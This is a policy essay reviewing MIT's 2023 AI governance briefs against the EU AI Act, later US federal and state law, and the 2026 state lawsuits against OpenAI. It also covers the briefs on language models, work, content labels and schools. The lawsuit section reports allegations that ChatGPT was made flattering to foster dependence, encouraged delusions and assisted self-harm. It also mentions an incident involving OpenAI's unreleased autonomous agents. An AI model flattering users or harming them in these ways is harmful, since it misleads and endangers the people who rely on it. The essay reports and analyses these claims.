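Huttenlocher and colleagues contrasted their plan with the European Union's AI Act, which they described as starting from scratch. EU negotiators agreed on the Act the week MIT prepared to announce its briefs, and it became law in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, and lists others as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight before selling them. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and those with the most powerful models have additional ones.

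Hiring is on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, the vendor of a hiring tool will have to check its data for bias before release, whether or not an applicant sues. The Act also requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them, so a small vendor does not have to bargain for it. The EU's 2025 code of practice for the most powerful models covers loss of control. The European approach is stronger on each of these points because it sets duties before anyone is harmed.

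The case for the MIT approach is that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration know their own fields, and that a company should not face two sets of rules for one activity. A fixed list can also go out of date quickly. The European Commission's first draft in 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. MIT EECS noted in December 2023 that these models had become a sticking point in the negotiations.

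The two approaches are closer than the brief implied. Like the brief, the Act uses a system's "intended purpose" to decide which duties apply and requires monitoring after release. The larger difference is that the Act imposes these duties directly, while the brief left many of them for agencies, contracts and courts to settle.

### US law since the brief

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* gave Congress much the same choice between using agencies' existing powers and creating new powers that apply across sectors. By December 2026, Congress had passed no general law of either kind, and the United States had no new AI regulator.

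President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, between the first draft of the brief and the final version. It told agencies to address AI in their own fields, much as the brief recommended, and required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In June 2026 he issued his own order on advanced AI and security (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

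That week Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The MIT brief had also called for audits, but mainly of particular uses such as hiring or medicine. Auditing the leading developers themselves, as the House draft would require, is a better way to catch problems that arise before release.

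A Senate draft went further in September. It would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft was one of dozens of AI bills before Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to remain but thought a federal standard had become possible.

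Colorado and California have written new rules for AI instead of extending old ones. In 2024 Colorado passed what Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* called the first comprehensive AI law. It gives developers of "high-risk" systems duties similar to the EU's, though the state later postponed it. In 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

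No congressional hearing, bill or government report appears to cite the framework brief, so its influence is undocumented. Ozdaglar presented it on 22 May 2024, but at a technology conference (MIT Technology Review, *Creating a Safe and Thriving AI Sector*, 2024). The brief's main ideas, such as audits and the use of existing agencies, were common in Washington at the time, so their appearance in later bills is not evidence that lawmakers took them from MIT.

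### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have provided the best test so far of applying existing law to AI. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counted ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, none of which was created for AI. The state asked for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. OpenAI has tried to keep the case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling*.

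On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but they coordinated the suits and used the same outside lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported a similar suit from Texas.

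OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The company introduced a version for teenagers in August, and the states' evidence may all predate it. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

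Parts of these suits closely match the MIT proposal. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports Arizona's claim that ChatGPT gives "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice. This claim applies the brief's central rule to a chatbot. Arizona also claims that OpenAI made false statements about safety and human oversight. That claim would hold the company to its own description of its product, which is what declaring a purpose was meant to make possible.

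The suits also cover matters that the brief had left to a new agency. Arizona accuses OpenAI of making ChatGPT flattering and humanlike so that users would depend on it, and calls this a deceptive practice because the company did not disclose it. Consumer-protection law can cover such conduct because it applies to almost anything a company sells. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal version, reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on the same day. The brief did not mention the commission or the state attorneys general, and so it understated how much existing law could cover.

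States have even used existing law to address loss of control. Iowa included a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and in November California sued over the Hugging Face attack under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. OpenAI has said a review of its models found nothing else close to that incident.

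A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and judges and juries in at least eleven states could reach different conclusions about the same product. Some of the October suits seek orders that could halt OpenAI's testing of advanced models until the company meets certain safeguards. A county judge would then decide a technical question about AI safety without the expert staff that the brief proposed for a new agency.

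The states may also settle before a court decides whether their reading of the law is right. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to teenagers and promised stronger protections on Facebook and Instagram. A similar settlement with OpenAI could protect many users, but it would not bind other AI companies.

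## The briefs on language models, work, labels and schools

Different groups of MIT researchers wrote the four topical briefs, which rely on existing law to different degrees. The brief on language models follows Huttenlocher's approach most closely, while the brief on work proposes changes to taxes and research funding that no court or regulator could make.

### Language models

In *Large Language Models*, Kim, Andreas and Hadfield-Menell (2023) argue that a developer's duties should depend on how general its model is and how it releases the model. A general model, such as GPT-4, has no set purpose, while a specialised one does a particular job, such as explaining learners' mistakes in the language app Duolingo. A developer can keep a model in-house, host it for customers to use over the internet, or let people download and run it themselves. The table gives the duties for each combination.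 "Red teaming" means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

| | In-house | Hosted | Downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Disclosure | Monitoring and disclosing how people use it; guardrails against misuse; audits | Risk assessment before release; documents on training data and evaluation; disclosure of risks and unsuitable uses |
| Specialised | Obeying the rules of its field; support for outside audits and red teaming | The same, plus guardrails against misuse | Obeying the rules of its field; risk assessment before release; documents on training data and intended uses |

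The duties depend mainly on how much control the developer has. A company that hosts a model can watch how customers use it, block misuse and fix a fault for everyone at once. A developer can do none of this after people have downloaded its model, and they can remove most guardrails with a little retraining. For downloadable models, Kim and colleagues therefore concentrate on what the developer does before release, and would make it liable for foreseeable harm. Outside researchers can, however, examine downloadable models more easily for faults and biases.

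Kim and colleagues would apply existing law to specialised models, as the framework brief does. They would hold a company to the same law if it used a general model, with little modification, for a specialised task. Outsiders may not know that a company is using a model in-house, so Kim and colleagues would require companies to disclose such use in regulated fields and to keep a copy of the model for investigators.

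The table puts the lightest duty on general models that a company keeps in-house, which looks like a mistake after the Hugging Face attack. Regulators could have learned through disclosure that OpenAI's unreleased models existed, but the company would not have had to test or contain them. The brief's summary also recommends a risk assessment, but only before release.

Kim and colleagues described two ways to introduce rules. A regulator could allow today's imperfect models if providers warn users, while announcing that stricter standards will apply after a set number of years. US regulators did this with cars, announcing the rule on backup cameras four years before it took effect. The regulator could also offer lighter duties, such as less liability or fewer audits, to providers that adopt safeguards voluntarily. This resembles deals in which landowners protect an endangered species and the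 government agrees not to restrict their use of the land. Kim and colleagues expected a mix of the two approaches to work best.

Both methods have a weakness. Carmakers already knew how to build a backup camera when regulators announced the rule, but one standard proposed for language models, a source for every factual claim, depended on research that had not yet succeeded. A regulator would therefore have had to guess the date. Fewer audits are a poor reward for adopting a safeguard, because people need audits to find out whether the safeguard works.

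The authors wanted more investment in several safeguards, including lasting watermarks and guaranteed forgetting. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's text that software can detect later. Guaranteed forgetting would remove a piece of information, such as how to make a biological weapon, so that no prompt could bring it out and nobody could recover it from the model's internal values. A guardrail only makes the model refuse to give the information. A guardrail is sometimes the better choice, since a model that moderates comments must recognise racial slurs without writing them.

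In 2026, neither watermarking text nor making a model forget information is as dependable as the authors wanted. Google watermarks text from its Gemini models, but a thorough rewrite can remove the mark. Researchers have repeatedly recovered information that developers had tried to delete from a model.

### Work

In the memo on work, *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023) describe how, for much of the twentieth century, machines took over old tasks while new industries created new ones, so people who left farming could find better-paid work in factories and offices. They argue that this balance broke down after about 1970. Automation continued, but fewer new tasks appeared for people without a four-year degree, and many of them ended up in low-paid service jobs.

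The three economists believe AI could continue this trend or help reverse it, depending on what companies and governments choose to build. They reject the idea that AI would reduce inequality by replacing well-paid professionals. An accountant who loses a job may compete for work with people who earn less, which pushes their pay down too. Automation also doesn't always raise productivity much. A company may save money by sending callers through automated phone menus, even if the service is worse. Some managers prefer machines because machines do not complain about pay or join unions.

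The alternative is AI that helps people do more. An electrician could use it to diagnose a rare fault, and a nurse could use it to treat routine problems that now go to a doctor. The memo cites three early studies in which AI tools helped programmers, writers and customer service agents. The agents became about 14 per cent more productive, and novices reached a level in three months that had previously taken ten.

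Acemoglu and colleagues asked the federal government to do five things:

- tax companies equally for employing people and for owning equipment or software
- limit the surveillance of workers through health and safety rules
- fund more research on AI that complements workers
- create a centre of AI expertise within the government
- use that expertise to advise on which tools public education and health programmes should adopt.

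The tax proposal would do the most to change companies' choices. According to the memo, US law taxes hiring people more heavily than buying software. A company may therefore automate a job even when a person would do it just as well for the same cost before tax.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, two of whom won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, returned to the subject with a fuller theory in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026). They define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they sort technologies into five types.

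| Type | Example | Is it pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper that replaces a hand tool | It depends |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | It depends |
| Automating | A robot that installs cables | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter, which lets less-trained staff check a patient's oxygen | It depends |
| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to install | Yes |

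Better tools don't necessarily help workers. An electrician who finishes jobs faster, for example, may also see the price of each job fall. Tools that narrow gaps in expertise help newcomers but expose experienced workers to more competition. This makes the memo's evidence look weaker, because in two of its three studies the AI tool helped the least skilled workers most.

The 2026 paper also tries to explain why companies do not build enough pro-worker AI. Workers with rare knowledge can often earn more at their firm than they could elsewhere. Managers can capture some of that extra pay for shareholders by automating the work, and they may benefit from doing so even if the firm then produces less. AI developers have built their businesses around selling automation, and many are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed people's abilities in all areas.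 At the paper's launch, its authors also blamed large firms for buying up promising start-ups, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026).

Acemoglu and colleagues offer nine policy directions. Five develop the memo's ideas: public spending on health care and education, government expertise, research grants, tax, and a voice for workers. The other four are prizes for competing developers, stricter antitrust enforcement, legal protection for people whose expertise companies use to train AI, and looser licensing rules, which would let a nurse practitioner with a good AI tool do some of a doctor's work.

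The economist Joshua Gans objected that their definition is paradoxical. Expertise earns high pay partly because few people have it, so a tool that gives more people the same ability can lower its price. Universal schooling did this to reading and writing, yet nobody thinks schooling was bad for workers. He also wanted a clear account of the market failure, like the one economists have for pollution, and called the policies a "laundry list" with no obvious link to a cause. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) took up his argument and added that officials cannot predict which technologies will create jobs. For example, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service.

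Gans is right that the definition is awkward, as one of the paper's examples shows. The paper describes a hypothetical tool that trains aircraft mechanics to repair spacecraft. It takes work from nobody at first, but those mechanics will face new competition when a better version trains newcomers faster. His complaint about market failure is less fair. A tax system that favours software over staff is a specific distortion, and the tax proposal would correct it directly. Several of the other policies, such as prizes and looser licensing, are less closely connected to the causes the paper identifies.

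The authors do not appear to have replied to Gans. But in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained*, published in June 2026, Johnson described pro-worker AI as AI used "in a way that increases the demand for human expertise". This wording avoids much of the paradox, because pay for a skill can rise even as more people gain it, as long as demand for it grows faster.

Other critics disagreed with the paper's whole direction. ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, defended automation as the main way living standards rise in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026). It cited official figures in which about 66 per cent of people who had lost long-held jobs were working again, and most of those in full-time work earned at least as much as before, though about a third of the total were not working. ITIF also called the authors "AI Luddites", although the authors had written that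 automation is not intrinsically undesirable and has made many services cheap. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, blamed slow wage growth on policies that had given employers too much power.

The biggest risk to the paper's argument is that AI may improve sooner than its three authors expected. In February 2026 they considered AGI distant and thought AI too unreliable to do most expert work alone, which is why they expected it to be more useful as a partner. As AI becomes more reliable, companies have less reason to keep the human expert. In July the three economists signed a call for urgent action (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026), which warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).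 Acemoglu, long a sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, told *AI & Tech Brief* that AI was likely to displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade (Guggenheim, 2026).

### Labels

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) advises lawmakers to decide what a label is for before they require one. A process-based label, such as "AI-generated", tells viewers how content was made. An impact-based label warns that content may mislead, however it was made. For example, an ordinary video can mislead if someone cuts out the context, while a digital artwork made with AI may deceive nobody.

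Members of the team had asked people in five countries what nine possible labels meant to them. People linked "AI-generated" with the use of AI, whether or not the content was misleading, and "manipulated" and "deepfake" with deception, whether or not anyone had used AI. Chinese participants took the translated word for "artificial" on its own to mean that a human had made the content.

The brief warns that process-based labels may lower belief in true content. In earlier experiments, people who saw a headline labelled as AI-generated believed it less even when it was true. A newspaper that used AI to help write an accurate story could therefore lose readers' trust by disclosing it. Labelling some AI images may also lead viewers to assume that unlabelled images are real, which the brief calls an "implied authenticity effect".

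This makes it important to label nearly everything that qualifies, which is hard. Platforms have often asked users to declare their own use of AI, but people who want to deceive will not. Detection software makes mistakes and is less reliable with new methods. Wittenberg and colleagues saw more promise in digital signatures, which record a file's origin when someone creates it. They suggested that governments could require companies to adopt the same standard, because the signatures work well only if most companies do.

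The team then tested labels on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in October and December 2023, reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025). Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Some saw the post without a label and others with one of several labels. Participants rated how likely they were to share it, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

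On average, labels cut belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A cut of 0.21 would move a typical participant from the middle of the unlabelled group to roughly its 42nd percentile, a modest change. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" cut belief by 0.14 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label saying both that AI had generated the image and that the image could mislead people cut belief by 0.34.

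The label "AI-generated" alone had little effect on whether people said they would share the post. The effects, 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, were too small to distinguish from chance. This may be fine for a platform that only wants to inform its users, but one that wants to stop false images from spreading needs to use a stronger label, remove such posts or show them to fewer people.

But these were stated intentions, and a survey can't show what people do when they scroll past hundreds of posts and may not notice a label. Some participants missed the label even when they saw only one post. The experiments also couldn't test the brief's warning about true content, because every image was misleading. Wittenberg went to work for Meta after the research, and two other authors had received research funding from Google, one of them from Meta as well. The results aren't favorable to those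 companies, though, because the weak "AI-generated" label most resembles the ones that several large platforms use.

Labels may be even less effective on written arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that AI wrote the message, some that a human expert did, and the rest nothing about the author. The labels did not make the messages significantly less persuasive. Labels probably do less here because readers can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it, whereas a photograph is evidence only if the event it shows happened.

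Lawmakers have mostly chosen process-based labels. Under their current timetables, California's AI Transparency Act and the labelling rules in the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, though the EU gave some systems already on the market a few more months to comply. California requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to let users add a visible label. The EU requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read, and requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025. In the US Congress, the bipartisan AI Labeling Act of 2023 never became law.

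None of these laws requires a label that calls content misleading. Such a requirement would force officials or companies to decide whether speech is true, which would be contentious anywhere and would face serious constitutional obstacles in the United States. But the laws therefore rely on the kind of label that had the least effect on whether people intended to share content.

### Schools

States and school districts run most of US education before college. *How Policy Can Help Ensure the Proper Use of AI in K-12* (DiPaola, Salazar-Gómez and colleagues, 2024) accepts that they should decide how to use AI, but calls for the federal government to do the work that most districts cannot afford, in five areas.

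First, the Department of Education and the National Science Foundation would pay for large studies of how AI affects learning in real classrooms, including how to help children whose education it has already harmed. On standards, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop tests for accuracy, fairness and privacy, and outside auditors would carry them out instead of the companies selling the tools. One privacy risk is that an AI tutor might record a child's full history with it, and its owner might sell the record to a toy advertiser.

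The authors listed several ways to encourage audits. The strictest was to bar any state or district that receives federal money from using unaudited AI, and the mildest was to pay for audits after a school had started using a tool. They did not choose among these options but wanted some federal minimum. They also proposed grants to help poorer districts buy AI tools that meet the standards. A district might have to promise not to cut its teaching staff while the grant lasted.

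The brief on schools opposes broad bans on AI in classrooms, but would not let children who are learning to read and write use it in ways that interfere with those skills. It advises teachers not to rely on software that claims to detect AI-written homework, because the software accuses too many innocent students. It also recommends teaching AI literacy across the curriculum. For example, students might discuss AI's effect on society in civics and its creative uses in art.

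To promote AI literacy, they ask the Department of Education to update the "common core standards" and add new ones for AI. But state leaders, not the department, developed the Common Core, which covers English and mathematics, and a 2015 federal law bars the department from pushing states to adopt it. Funding teaching materials and teacher training, which they also propose, is more realistic.

The federal government has since acted mainly on literacy and guidance. In April 2025 Trump issued an executive order to promote AI literacy and the use of AI in education. The Department of Education also sent out a letter on using federal money for AI, according to the John Locke Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*. But the administration has tried to close the department, which the brief relied on for much of the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* warned that proposed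 cuts at the National Science Foundation would make it harder to study AI's effects on students. In December 2026 the administration withdrew more than 100 of the department's guidance documents, according to Klein's *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (2026). One of them dealt with AI bias, which the brief had listed among the main potential harms.

States have done more. By the end of 2025 more than 30 had issued guidance or policy frameworks on AI in schools, according to the Manhattan Institute's *One Size Does Not Fit All*, though few of these considered how AI affects children of different ages. The Education Commission of the States' *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2026) lists several laws that go beyond guidance. Ohio requires every school district to adopt an AI policy, and Arkansas requires public bodies, including districts, to leave final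 decisions to a human employee. These rules fill a gap, since only 31 per cent of public schools had a written policy on students' use of AI in December 2024. But schools cannot learn from a written policy whether a product is accurate or protects children's data. Independent audits could establish this, but the federal government still does not require them.
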